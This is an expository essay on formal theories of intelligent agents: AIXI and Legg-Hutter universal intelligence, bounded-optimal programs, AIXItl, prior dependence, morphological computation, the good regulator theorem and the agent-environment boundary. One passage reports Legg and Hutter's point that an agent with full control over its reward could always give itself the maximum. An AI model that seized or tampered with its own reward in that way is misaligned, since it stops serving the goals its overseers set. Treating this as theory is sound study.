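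A complicated body starts with a very small weight, but experience can make up for this. Suppose a simpler but false environment is a million bits shorter than the true one and gives the actual percept half as much probability in each cycle. After a million cycles, the two have equal weight, and from then on the true one has more. Hutter considers exchanges of about 2^16 bits per cycle over about 2^24 cycles, or about a trillion bits, and assumes that the rules of the world are much shorter than that. A mechanism that takes a million bits to describe easily meets this assumption.

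Hutter's *A Complete Theory of Everything (Will Be Subjective)* (2010) adds up similar description lengths for theories of physics. Hutter argues that a theory of the universe cannot predict what an observer will see until it is combined with an account of where the observer is and what they can perceive. A complete theory therefore consists of a program for the universe and a program that extracts the observer's observations from it, and he prefers the pair with the smallest total length. The extracting program resembles the function *perceive*, but it also has to locate the observer. In Goodwin's model, the agent's location is part of the initial external state, so D accounts for it.

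Suppose a robot starts in one of 2^20 rooms, about a million. If D specifies the room, the description of D needs about 20 more bits, which lowers the weight of μ by a factor of about a million. If D gives every room the same probability, the description is shorter, but the robot's actual room has a probability of only about one in a million. The actual starting point therefore has about the same weight either way.

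### A version of Υ for one body

To show what the standard measure leaves out, we can write down a variant that keeps the body fixed. This variant is only an illustration. Choose a mechanism M, and let W range over the computable worlds in which M can operate. Each W includes its own distribution over initial states and its own reward rule, and its rewards never add up to more than 1. If μ(W, M) is the environment that the construction produces from W and M, then

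Υ_M(π) = Σ(W) 2^(−K(W)) · V(π, μ(W, M)).

The body no longer adds any bits to a world's complexity, because every world in the sum has the same body. By the inequality above, a world's weight in Υ_M can be up to about 2^K(M) times its environment's weight in Υ. Υ_M excludes environments that M cannot produce. For example, if M's only sensor is a thermometer that always reads 20, no environment with a reading of 21 contributes to Υ_M.

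This variant can also rank bodies. Each body M could be scored by the highest Υ_M that any policy achieves. The original umbrella world W contributes at most 0.79 × 2^(−K(W)) to this score with the original sensor, and at most 0.97 × 2^(−K(W)) with a perfect sensor. The same policy is used in every world, so it may not reach the maximum in each. The ranking would also depend on the choice of universal machine, as Υ does.

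### Success outside the agent and reward inside the percept

Goodwin judges success by the external chronicle, and the controller need not be told whether it succeeded, whereas AIXI's controller receives its reward as part of the percept. We can convert a Goodwin task with a fixed end time into a reward task by adding a record of the chronicle to the WORLD, scaling the utility to lie between 0 and 1, and giving it as a single reward at the end. The value of a policy is then its expected scaled utility.

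If the rewards arrive earlier, they can act as an extra sensor. Suppose it rains on both of two days with probability 0.3, and otherwise on neither. The umbrella's motor always works, but its rain sensor always reads "dry". The agent gets half a point for each day on which the umbrella is in the right position. Without feedback, the best controller keeps the umbrella closed on both days and scores 0.70 on average. If the first half-point arrives after the first day, the controller can infer from a missing reward that it is raining and open the umbrella on the second day. The umbrella is then always in the right position on the second day, so the average score rises to 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.85.

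The expected perceptiveness of this mechanism is 0.70, but V*(μ) is 0.85. The two are guaranteed to be equal only if the rewards give the controller no useful information before its last command, as when the whole reward comes at the end.

Hutter has the environment supply the reward because humans will eventually be the environment that the agent communicates with, and they want to determine what counts as good. Legg and Hutter are less comfortable with this because the universe itself does not define rewards for particular agents, and humans interpret events as good or bad internally, as with the pain of touching something hot. But an agent with complete control over its reward could always give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs.

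Legg and Hutter consider it more accurate to include a third component, a goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent. The reward rule in the construction above plays this role. For their purposes, though, they treat the goal system as part of the environment. The limit on total reward is then a property of the goal system, so it need not be a law of the universe, which would be odd.

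### Goals and memory in Goertzel's model

Legg and Hutter quote AI researcher Ben Goertzel's informal definition of intelligence, "Achieving complex goals in complex environments". His later paper, *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), extends their formal model by separating goals from environments. A goal is a function that assigns rewards to stretches of the history, and the environment sends the agent a symbol for the current goal. The symbol does not describe the goal, so the agent has to learn what the symbol means from other observations.

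His measure, "pragmatic general intelligence", averages performance over pairs of environments and goals. The weights can favour the environments and goals that matter in practice instead of following 2^(−K), so a system can score well by doing well on those. *Engineering General Intelligence* (2014), by Goertzel, Cassio Pennachin and Nil Geisweiller, adds a long-term memory and a short-term workspace. At each step, the agent can act on either of these as well as on the environment.

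These additions restore much of what Goodwin describes inside the controller, but not the mechanism, since observations and actions are still symbols that pass directly between agent and environment. However, one could use the adjustable weights to represent a body indirectly, by giving weight only to environments that a particular body can produce, as Υ_M does.

### What the reduction gains and loses

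The main argument for treating the mechanism as part of the environment is generality. A theorem about all environments covers every fixed body, so it doesn't have to be proved again for robots with wheels. For example, Legg and Hutter report that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. AIXI also doesn't need a separate theory of its motors, because it learns what its commands do in the same way as it learns everything else about the environment μ.

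A controller's expected reward depends only on its policy and μ, so details that μ leaves out cannot change which policy is best. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that if an agent performs well in a wide range of environments, it does not matter whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of answers.

The objection is that a designer choosing between a better sensor and a better motor cannot find the answer in μ, as the two umbrella worlds show. The designer could construct a separate μ for each possible body and compare the best values, but would first need Goodwin's separate descriptions of the world and the mechanism.

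The reduction also makes it impossible to compare agents under identical luck. Suppose an agent chooses between two boxes. In one version, a coin toss puts a prize in both boxes or in neither. In another, it puts a prize in exactly one. In both versions each box contains a prize half the time, so μ is the same. In the first version, an agent that always opens the left box and one that always opens the right box do equally well from every initial state, so Goodwin's relation ranks them as equally successful. In the second, each wins exactly when the other loses, so the relation does not rank them at all.

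## The machine that runs the controller

Goodwin's control function and AIXI's policy both turn percepts into commands, and neither definition includes a computer. But if the controller is a program, some machine has to run it. The same chess program can find a good move on a fast machine and run out of time on a slow one.

### Function, program and architecture

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper from 1995, distinguish three things:

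- the agent function, which gives a command for every sequence of percepts;
- the agent program, P, which a designer writes;
- the architecture, M, which runs the program.

The architecture runs a program for one time step at a time:

M : (program, internal state, percept) → (command, next internal state)

For a fixed program, this has the same form as Goodwin's control function, so his controller corresponds to a program and a machine together. Russell and Subramanian also describe the architecture as the link between program and environment, which would make it part of the mechanism. But in their formal definitions, M only runs the program, and the function that turns states into percepts belongs to the environment.

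Running P on M determines a command after every sequence of percepts, so the pair implements an agent function, written Agent(P, M). The machine can execute only a finite number of instructions per time step. If the program has not reached a decision by the end of a step, M sends an empty command or repeats the last one. Suppose an umbrella program running on M needs three time steps to detect rain in a camera image, so it sends two empty commands and then "open". On a machine three times as fast, it sends "open" in the first step, so the same program implements a different function.

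A function is feasible on M if some program running on M implements it. Feasibility is stricter than computability, because each command must come at the right time step, not just eventually. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but Russell and Subramanian remark that it might take 10^50 times too long. It would also fail to respond to the percept that its time has run out. The function that always plays the best move in time is therefore not feasible on an ordinary computer.

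### The best program for a machine

Since the best function may be infeasible, Russell and Subramanian choose among programs instead. A program is bounded-optimal for the machine M and a class of environments E if it is

P_opt = argmax(P) V(P, M, E)

where P ranges over the programs that M can run. V(P, M, E) is the expected utility when M runs P, averaged over the environments in E. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or 2^26 bits, can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. At least one of them has the best expected result in tournament chess against a given population of grandmasters, though nobody knows which.

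An older proposal was that the agent should pick the best computations for each decision, allowing for the time they take. Russell and Subramanian object that picking the computations also takes time and is often harder than the original decision. Under bounded optimality, the designer instead compares whole programs before the agent starts.

We can use this idea to divide the controller's loss in Goodwin's scheme. If the mechanism stays the same,

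expected success ≤ best score of any program on M ≤ expected perceptiveness.

Suppose the umbrella agent receives three readings before the umbrella's position matters. The best controller follows the majority and scores 0.88, but it has to store the earlier readings. On a machine without memory, the best program follows the latest reading and scores 0.79. If the actual program never opens the umbrella, it scores 0.70, which is 0.18 below the best controller. About half of that shortfall comes from the machine and half from the program.

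### Sorting mail against a deadline

Russell and Subramanian apply bounded optimality to a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. Letters arrive at random times, and the machine must finish with each one before the next arrives. Its program is a sequence of recognition procedures. When a signal indicates that the next letter is arriving, the machine uses the answer from the best procedure it has completed.

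They illustrate the calculation with three procedures. A takes 2 seconds and has an expected reward of 0.2, B takes 5 seconds and has 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds and has 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. If the machine runs A, B and C in that order, A finishes at 2 seconds and B at 7, but C never finishes in time. The expected reward is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same calculation for other programs, and for a machine twice as fast, gives:

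| Program | Original machine | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.160 | 0.180 |
| B alone | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| C alone | 0.210 | 0.455 |
| A, then B, then C | 0.250 | 0.435 |

No sequence of these procedures does better than 0.25 on the original machine or 0.455 on the faster one. Running B by itself is therefore bounded-optimal on the original machine, but on the faster machine the bounded-optimal choice is to run C by itself.

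Russell and Subramanian simulated the mail sorter with 40 neural networks whose running times ranged from 1 to 40. They assumed that a network with running time t has an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t). The best single network and the best sequence both performed best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7 per cent better on the same hardware. At slower rates, the sequence's advantage came from rejecting fewer letters, because a short network had already produced an answer if the next letter came early.

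### What a faster machine can make up for

Because the best program changes with the machine, results about exact bounded optimality are fragile. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program P has it on M if there are constants k and n₀ such that

V*(P, kM, n) ≥ V*(P′, M, n)

for every program P′ and every n above n₀. Here n measures the complexity of an environment, V* is the lowest value over all environments of complexity n, and kM is the machine M made k times faster. In other words, P needs only a machine faster by a fixed factor to match any rival in the worst case. For ordinary computing problems, where a program receives one input and the value of a correct answer falls with running time, they show that this is equivalent to the usual notion of an asymptotically optimal algorithm.

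They then construct a single universal program that has this property for many kinds of time pressure. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. With the three procedures above, it does nothing for the first deadline, runs A for the second and third, and runs C for the fourth. To match another program's result at time t, the universal program has to finish the run for the first deadline in its list that is at least t. That deadline is less than 2t, and all the runs up to and including that one take less than 4t in total, so a machine four times as fast finishes them by time t. On such a machine, the universal program scores about 0.55 in the example, and a program designed for that deadline scores 0.58.

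The result holds only if time pressure doesn't change which of two actions is better, though it may change how much each is worth. The program also needs a way to determine when to stop. If the deadline is random, a signal must mark it. If the effect of time is known in advance, the designer can supply a target quality at which to stop. If the programs in the sequence are only asymptotically bounded-optimal, the required speed-up is four times their largest constant.

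### AIXItl

No machine can run AIXI because its formula is uncomputable. Hutter therefore constructed a computable agent, AIXItl, to compete with all programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t computation steps per cycle.

The obvious method is to run all these programs and follow the best one. However, the proper standard for comparing them is their expected reward under AIXI's mixture of environments, which is also uncomputable. Hutter instead has each program issue an estimate of its own future reward with every command. To exclude boasters, he admits only programs with a formal proof that their estimates never exceed the true expected reward. A third limit, here called L, sets the length of the proofs in bits. The agent then works as follows:

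1. Before the first cycle, check all 2^L strings of L bits and keep the programs whose honesty they prove.
2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history for up to t steps. If a program does not finish, set its estimate to zero.
4. Send the command of the program with the highest estimate.

Hutter proves that AIXItl's reward estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the three limits. A program with better commands can lose the vote if it cannot justify a high estimate in time, or if the proof that it never overestimates its reward is too long or does not exist. The winner can change from cycle to cycle, so a program may have to continue another's strategy. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game.

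Each cycle takes time of order t·2^l, because there are up to about 2^l programs to run. If l is 100 bits, enough for about 12 characters of text, and t is one microsecond, a cycle could take about 4 × 10^16 years. The initial search for proofs takes about L²·2^L steps, typically far more than a cycle, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

AIXItl is not bounded-optimal, because it uses up to 2^l times as much computation per cycle as the programs it competes with. Russell and Subramanian would accept a constant factor in speed, but not an enormous one. Slow computation can also reduce a mail sorter's reward, but not AIXItl's, because the environment in Hutter's model waits for each command.

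### The machine that defines simplicity

The universal machine U in the formulas of AIXI and Υ runs the candidate environments, whereas M runs the controller. U's programming language determines which environments have short programs and therefore large weights.

Switching to another universal machine changes every complexity K by at most a constant. For a program that only predicts a computable sequence, this adds at most a constant number of errors, because the next symbol arrives whatever the program predicts. But an agent's percepts depend on its commands. If its weights make a harmless command look disastrous, it never sends the command, so it doesn't discover the mistake.

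Jan Leike and Hutter construct such a case in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Let ξ be the usual weighted mixture of environments, and let π be any computable policy, such as "always send the same command". They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent obeys π, but gives zero reward forever once it disobeys. They then choose a universal machine that produces the mixture

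ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. While the agent obeys, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so no evidence can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, ν keeps about 99 per cent of the weight. If values range from 0 to 1, disobedience is worth at most about 0.0099. AIXI therefore obeys π as long as ξ gives obedience a value above 0.01.

For example, π might predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the rest wrong. AIXI then earns a third of the possible reward, less than it would earn by guessing at random. An agent that maximizes only its next reward avoids the problem, because it has no later rewards to lose.

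A second machine makes every policy optimal for an agent with two commands and a lifetime of m cycles. Every program on this machine starts with m extra bits, one for each cycle, and the agent's command is reversed in each cycle whose bit is 1. All patterns of extra bits have equal weight, so every sequence of commands has the same expected reward. AIXI's behaviour then depends only on how it breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes another choice of weights, the "Gödel prior", under which AIXItl takes no action.

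*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also notes that the tie between all policies disappears if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

These constructions also affect Υ, because its weights come from U. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI built with one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a Υ defined with another. They also prove that any computable policy, including "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine defining Υ is chosen to suit it. One of their proofs needs only AIXI's first command. It chooses a machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where that command leads to zero reward forever and any other leads to full reward forever. Υ's ranking of policies therefore depends on the choice of U.

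### Natural machines and exploration

The theorems show that no guarantee holds for every universal machine, but they do not show that an ordinary one would make AIXI behave badly. One reply is therefore to allow only natural machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines they use are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. They report that Markus Müller looked for a definition in 2010 by having universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter translation programs being more likely. He hoped to find a stable long-run distribution over machines, but none exists.

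Another option is to require short translating programs between U and a trusted machine. If m is large, this would exclude the machine that reverses commands, because running an ordinary program on it takes m extra bits. The machine that enforces π is harder to exclude, because it needs only 7 extra bits when ε = 0.01, and the translation in the other direction is also short if π is simple. This option would also still require someone to choose the trusted machine.

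A second reply is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts the negative results but suggests that Thompson sampling can alleviate them. An agent that uses this method picks an environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. In the example with ε = 0.01, about one pick in a hundred would be an environment other than ν, and the agent might then disobey π. If it still received rewards, it would know that the threat was false.

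If the threat were true, though, the experiment would be fatal. Leike and Hutter raise this problem for BayesExp, an exploring agent whose average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, for any choice of U. BayesExp has to try commands that it considers very likely to be dangerous. It can also meet this standard of optimality by falling into a trap, because the best policy inside a trap may be easy to find even if it earns almost nothing. Exploration changes only the agent, so Υ still depends on U.

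Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of U, though they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard for AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes universal AI, the theory to which AIXI belongs, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. The report, which Hutter and Legg co-wrote, also calls universal AI theoretically well understood.

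### Computational dualism

Michael Timothy Bennett, of the Australian National University, thinks the dependence on U results from a wider mistake. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) compares the idea of a software mind to Descartes's theory that an immaterial mind moves the body through the pineal gland. In "computational dualism", software takes the place of the mind, and the machine that interprets it takes the place of the gland.

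Bennett (2025), in _What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_, distinguishes the software f₁, the hardware f₂, which turns software into behaviour, and the environment f₃, which turns behaviour into success or failure. The result is f₃(f₂(f₁)). Since changing the hardware can change the result, Bennett considers claims about performance based on f₁ alone pointless.

This argument is correct about programs, and Russell and Subramanian's definitions already allow for it. Their Agent(P, M) is f₂(f₁), and their value V(P, M, E) includes the machine. However, Υ is a measure of policies, not programs, and a policy is the behaviour f₂(f₁). Two computers that implement the same policy therefore have the same Υ, however different their hardware. Υ does depend on the reference machine U, but U need not be the hardware that runs the agent.

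Bennett uses f₂ for both machines, but a designer can simply specify the hardware, whereas choosing U requires a reason to prefer it over the alternatives. Bennett also claims that the choice of U can make any software agent optimal under Υ. Leike and Hutter prove this only for agents with a finite lifetime. For other agents, they prove that the choice of U can bring a computable policy arbitrarily close to the maximum.

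Bennett's alternative describes mind, body and environment as a single system. It starts from a set of possible states and represents the body as a finite vocabulary of facts about them. A task specifies some inputs and the correct outputs. The learner chooses the "weakest" rule that fits the known examples, meaning the one compatible with the most statements in the vocabulary, instead of the one with the shortest description. Bennett reports that in experiments with binary arithmetic, this improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent over choosing the rule with the shortest description.

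*Intelligence as Computation* (2024) also rejects the division between brain and body, but by treating both as computation, whether digital, analog or quantum. It offers no replacement for Υ's weights, whereas Bennett claims an objective upper bound on intelligence.

Bennett's bound assumes that all tasks are equally likely. He argues that any other distribution would imply that the environment prefers some goals to others. But the set of tasks depends on the vocabulary, so "equally likely" means something different in each one. Bennett avoids choosing a vocabulary by using the one that contains every possible fact, though he admits that no system we can build could use it. Even then, the set of tasks depends on which states the theory counts as distinct. His bound therefore depends on a list of states and on equal weights for the tasks built from them, though not on a universal machine.

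## How much work the mechanism does for the controller

A well-suited body can make some of a controller's computation unnecessary. Tad McGeer's Passive Dynamic Walker of 1990 is a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a slope with no controller. Its gait comes from gravity, the slope, and the lengths and weights of its parts. The humanoid robot Asimo has a controller that steers every part of its legs throughout each step. Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, treat these two machines as opposite extremes of morphological computation, which is the contribution that the body and its surroundings, rather than the controller, make to behaviour.

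### The sensorimotor loop as probability kernels

To measure this contribution, Zahedi and Ay use a model called the sensorimotor loop. It consists of kernels, which are functions that return a probability for each possible output instead of a single output. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2014), in *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*, give a version with four kernels, which correspond closely to Goodwin's functions:

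| Kernel | Input | Output | Goodwin's counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | world state | percept | perceive |
| φ | memory, percept | next memory | control (the new state) |
| π | next memory | command | control (the command) |
| α | world state, command | next world state | effects, then consequence |

The "world state" includes the agent's body, so it corresponds to Goodwin's external state. The command depends on the percept only through the updated memory, as in a Moore machine. Montúfar and colleagues treat behaviour as the sequence of world states, much as Goodwin does with his external chronicle. For most of their results they use a reactive loop without memory, in which π turns the percept directly into a command.

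The model uses a single kernel, α, for the effectors and the laws of nature together, as the function *next* did when we absorbed the mechanism into AIXI's environment. A measure based on α therefore includes the contributions of both the legs and the slope. To find the contribution of the legs alone, we would have to change the legs and keep the slope the same.

### Measuring morphological computation

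Let w be the present world state, a the command and w′ the next world state. Zahedi and Ay propose two measures. The first starts from zero and adds credit for the influence of the present state:

MC_W = (1 / log₂|W|) · Σ p(w, a, w′) log₂ [ p(w′ | w, a) / p(w′ | a) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of w, a and w′, and |W| is the number of world states. The logarithm compares two predictions of the next state, one from the present state and the command, the other from the command alone. If knowing the present state does not improve the prediction, the measure is 0.

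The second measure starts from one and subtracts the influence of the command:

MC_A = 1 − (1 / log₂|W|) · Σ p(w, a, w′) log₂ [ p(w′ | w, a) / p(w′ | w) ]

Suppose the world's state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a fair coin sets the command to 0 or 1. With two states, log₂|W| is 1, so MC_W is a number of bits. If the world keeps its state whatever the command, the actual next state has probability 1 given w and a, but only ½ given a alone, so MC_W is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the next state is a copy of the command, both probabilities are 1 and MC_W is 0.

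Both measures agree in these two cases, but they can disagree in others:

| Next world state | MC_W | MC_A |
|---|---|---|
| same as the present state | 1 | 1 |
| copy of the command | 0 | 0 |
| coin toss that ignores both | 0 | 1 |
| present state, reversed if the command is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| present state if it equals the command, otherwise a coin toss | 0.31 | 0.69 |

In the third row, nothing influences the next state, so MC_W has no influence to add and MC_A has none to subtract. In the fourth row, the next state depends jointly on the present state and the command. MC_W counts this joint influence as the world's, while MC_A counts it as the command's.

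The random command matters because, as Zahedi and Ay conclude, the influences of the state and the command are not easily separated in a fully deterministic reactive loop. Suppose a perfect sensor reports the state and the controller always sends it back as the command. Knowing the command is then the same as knowing the state, so MC_W is 0 and MC_A is 1, even if the world would have kept its state anyway.

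A high score also does not mean the body is useful. A robot with dead motors, standing still in one of two possible positions, scores a full bit if the world state consists only of its position. Zahedi and Ay say that their measures do not assess the quality of a behaviour.

One test of the measures used a simulated pendulum that a controller had to keep rotating at one turn per second. The controller could adjust the force 100 times a second, but it acted only when the measured speed differed from the target by more than a threshold. Since a real agent has no access to the full world state, the formulas used sensor readings in place of world states. With a high threshold and no noise, the controller stopped applying force after about two seconds, and inertia kept the pendulum rotating. The version of MC_W for sensor readings was then about 0.54, its highest value in the experiment. With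 a threshold of zero, the controller corrected the speed at every step, and the measure fell to nearly 0.

The pendulum was the same in both runs, so the score does not depend on the body alone. The score also exaggerates the difference, because the speed can be inferred from the commands of a controller that responds to every deviation without noise, as in the one-bit example. *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping* (Ghazi-Zahedi, Haeufle and colleagues, 2015) likewise found that morphological computation depends on the behaviour and the current state, so it is not a property of the body alone.

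### How small a controller can be

Zahedi and Ay deliberately left the complexity of the controller out of their measures. Montúfar and colleagues instead ask how small a controller can be if it only has to produce the behaviours its body allows.

Their starting point is that different policies can produce the same behaviour. In the reactive loop, the probability of moving from w to w′ is

P(w′ | w) = Σ(s, a) β(s | w) · π(a | s) · α(w′ | w, a)

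where s ranges over the percepts and a over the commands. Two policies that give the same P for every w and w′ are equivalent. The dimension of the set of all possible P, written d, is the number of independent ways in which a change of policy can change the behaviour.

For example, suppose a thermometer reads "cold" in a cold room, and in a warm room it reads "warm" or "hot" with equal probability. The controller can send "on" or "off". A policy consists of three numbers, the probabilities of "on" after each reading. In the warm room, only the average of the last two affects the behaviour, so d is 2. A policy that always sends "on" after "warm" and never after "hot" produces the same behaviour as one that sends "on" with probability 1/2 after either, provided both respond to "cold" in the same way. If the heating's switch is broken, d is 0 and every policy is equivalent.

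This redundancy allows a smaller controller. A policy is a table with an entry for each pair of percept and command, and Montúfar and colleagues prove that every possible behaviour can be produced by a policy with at most |S| + d non-zero entries, where |S| is the number of percepts. A deterministic policy has one non-zero entry per percept, so randomness requires at most d more. In the thermometer example, the table has six entries, but five non-zero ones are always enough, because the controller needs to randomise after at most one of "warm" and "hot".

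They apply this result to conditional restricted Boltzmann machines, random neural networks whose input and output units connect only through a layer of hidden units. A network of this kind can approximate every behaviour that the body allows if the number of hidden units, m, satisfies

m ≥ |S| + d − 1.

If the behaviours of interest produce only some of the percepts, |S| counts only those, and d is the dimension for that restricted set. The theorem gives a sufficient size, so a smaller network might also work.

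### The walking robot

To test the formula, Montúfar and colleagues simulated a six-legged robot with two joints per leg. Ten times a second, the controller received the angles of the 12 joints and sent 12 target angles. Each angle had 16 possible values, so the network needed 48 binary input units and 48 binary output units.

The target behaviour was a tripod gait, in which the robot alternates between two sets of three legs. A simple program produced it by sending regular oscillations to the joints, with 50 time steps to a stride. The researchers recorded 100,000 percepts and discarded the rarest, keeping 80 per cent of the data, which left 63 different percepts. They estimated from the recorded transitions that d was 3, so the predicted size was 63 + 3 − 1 = 65 hidden units.

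They then trained 100 networks of each size from 1 to 100 hidden units to imitate the gait, and let each network control the robot in ten 30-second runs. For each size they recorded the longest distance in its 1,000 runs, because they wanted to know what a network of that size could do, not how reliably it learned. The target gait covered 20.6 metres. The best networks came close to that distance at around the predicted 65 hidden units, and Montúfar and colleagues call the estimate "fairly tight".

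A network that could represent every policy, without using any facts about the body, would need at least about 8 × 10²⁶ hidden units. The body accounts for only part of the difference. There are 16¹², or about 280 trillion, possible percepts, and if all of them mattered, the formula would require at least about that many hidden units. Most of the remaining reduction comes from requiring only a single gait, which produces little more than one common percept for each time step of a stride. The prediction also depends on the 80 per cent cut-off, though the researchers chose it before they had the results.

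An even smaller controller is possible in principle. Montúfar and colleagues describe a family of policies with only d adjustable numbers that can produce every behaviour. In the thermometer example, the family has one number for "cold" and one shared by "warm" and "hot". But the designer must know the kernels α and β to construct the family, so knowledge of the body is built into the controller's fixed structure. Montúfar and colleagues also analyse only reactive controllers in detail. When a controller has memory, the next world state can depend on a longer history, and they leave the full analysis of that case to future work.

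### Conant and Ashby's theorem

Goodwin's deliberative controller relies on its models, but the Passive Dynamic Walker has nowhere to store a model. A theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seems to rule out success without one. The paper considers a regulator that responds to events in a system, which occur with fixed probabilities. The event s and the response r together determine an outcome z. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, making them as predictable as possible.

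The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its response by a function h, so that r = h(s). The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response to an event and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the outcome that is already more likely overall would make the outcomes more predictable. The regulator was therefore not optimal after all.
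2. If several responses to the same event lead to the same outcome, the regulator can keep one and drop the others. What remains is a function from events to responses.

Suppose a room stays at 21 degrees if the regulator heats it in cold weather and cools it in hot weather. The function h then pairs "cold" with "heat" and "hot" with "cool". Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system.

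The usual objection is that this is much weaker than the title suggests. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that people normally use "making a model" to mean reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them. He argues that the claim is false in that sense. The function h can even be constant. If the room is so well insulated that it stays at 21 degrees in any weather, a regulator that always does nothing is optimal, and its "model" contains no information about the weather.

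The theorem also does not cover every good regulator. If a room has two identical heaters, a regulator that tosses a coin to choose between them can be optimal, although its response is not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such regulators and call them unnecessarily complex. Another weakness is that their criterion measures only predictability, so a room that is always at 5 degrees scores as well as one that is always at 21. The proof also assumes that the regulator can distinguish every event s and respond to each differently, which a controller with an imperfect sensor cannot do.

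### Models that an observer ascribes

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) redefines both "good regulator" and "model" to prove a version of the theorem that applies to every good regulator, including those with limited sensors.

Their agent is a deterministic controller whose command depends on its memory state. At each step the agent sends a command, the environment changes and returns a percept, and the agent updates its memory. An observer chooses a "good set" of acceptable pairs of memory and environment states. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty "regulating set" that the system never leaves once inside. This is less demanding than Goodwin's definition of success, which requires the agent to succeed from every initial state of its task.

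To ascribe a model, the observer assigns each memory state x a set B(x) of environment states and treats these as the states the agent believes possible in x. For the beliefs to change consistently, the set B(x′) for the agent's next memory state x′ must contain every state that results from applying the agent's command to a state in B(x) and that fits the percept. B(x′) may also contain other states, because the agent may forget information.

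A thermostat shows what the definition requires. Suppose each time step raises the room by one degree if the heating is on and lowers it by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then reads the new temperature, and changes its stored bit to "on" below 20 and to "off" above 22. The good set contains every pair with a temperature from 19 to 23 degrees. Once the thermostat has settled, the temperature rises from 19 to 23 and falls back again, so the regulating set gives these beliefs:

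- B(on) = {19, 20, 21, 22};
- B(off) = {20, 21, 22, 23}.

If the bit is "on" and the next reading is 21, the only temperature that fits is 21. The bit stays "on", and 21 belongs to B(on), so the beliefs are consistent. The thermostat receives an exact temperature but retains only a range of four. If the reading is 23, the bit changes to "off", and 23 belongs to B(off).

Virgo and colleagues prove that this construction always works. Given a regulating set, B(x) is the set of environment states paired with x in that set. The system never leaves the regulating set, so the beliefs update consistently. The agent always "believes" that its goal is satisfied because the regulating set lies within the good set. Conversely, if beliefs of this kind are consistent with the actual environment, a regulating set exists.

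The update follows the same logic as the estimate in Goodwin's deliberative controller, but that controller computes its estimate, whereas the thermostat only stores one bit. The rules for how the room changes are in the observer's description of the thermostat.

The theorem sets no minimum size for the controller. Virgo and colleagues' extreme case is a doorstop, which has only one state, so its "belief" is always the whole regulating set, however complicated the environment is. They call this model trivial and doubt that it is worth taking seriously. The Passive Dynamic Walker fits the same description if we treat it as an agent with a single memory state. Its legs and the slope keep it within the range of positions that make up its gait, without a controller having to track them. A detective who eliminates suspects is at the other extreme, because the beliefs we ascribe to the detective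 change with every clue.

Virgo and colleagues emphasise that the observer chooses the good set, the regulating set and the boundary of the agent, so different observers may ascribe different beliefs to the same system. Suppose the thermostat's room also contains a lamp that nobody ever switches on or off. An observer could choose a regulating set that includes only states in which the lamp is on, only states in which it is off, or both. Under the first choice, the observer would describe the thermostat as certain that the lamp is on, although it has no sensor for light.

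## Where the boundary is drawn and what then counts as an agent

An observer who ascribes beliefs to a thermostat first has to decide which parts of the room belong to the thermostat. Goodwin has to draw a similar boundary because he wants to compare different agents in the same environment. He defines the environment as whatever existed before someone built the agent, and the agent as whatever the builder added.

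Sutton and Barto (2018) instead draw the boundary by control in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on learning from rewards. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they place anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily outside the agent. A robot's motors, linkages and sensors therefore belong to the environment, and so do a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The boundary does not depend on what the agent knows, since someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. In a footnote, they say they use "agent" for what engineers call a controller because the word means more to a wide audience.

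### Two rules for one robot arm

One of the textbook's examples is a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. Its program receives the angle and velocity of each joint and sets the voltage of each motor. The reward is 1 for every object placed, minus a small penalty for jerky movement. If a workshop buys the arm and its program together, the two rules divide the system as follows:

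| Part | Goodwin | Sutton and Barto |
|---|---|---|
| program that chooses the voltages | agent (controller) | agent |
| joint sensors | agent (mechanism) | environment |
| motors, linkages and gripper | agent (mechanism) | environment |
| calculation of the reward | part of the task | environment |
| bench and objects | environment | environment |

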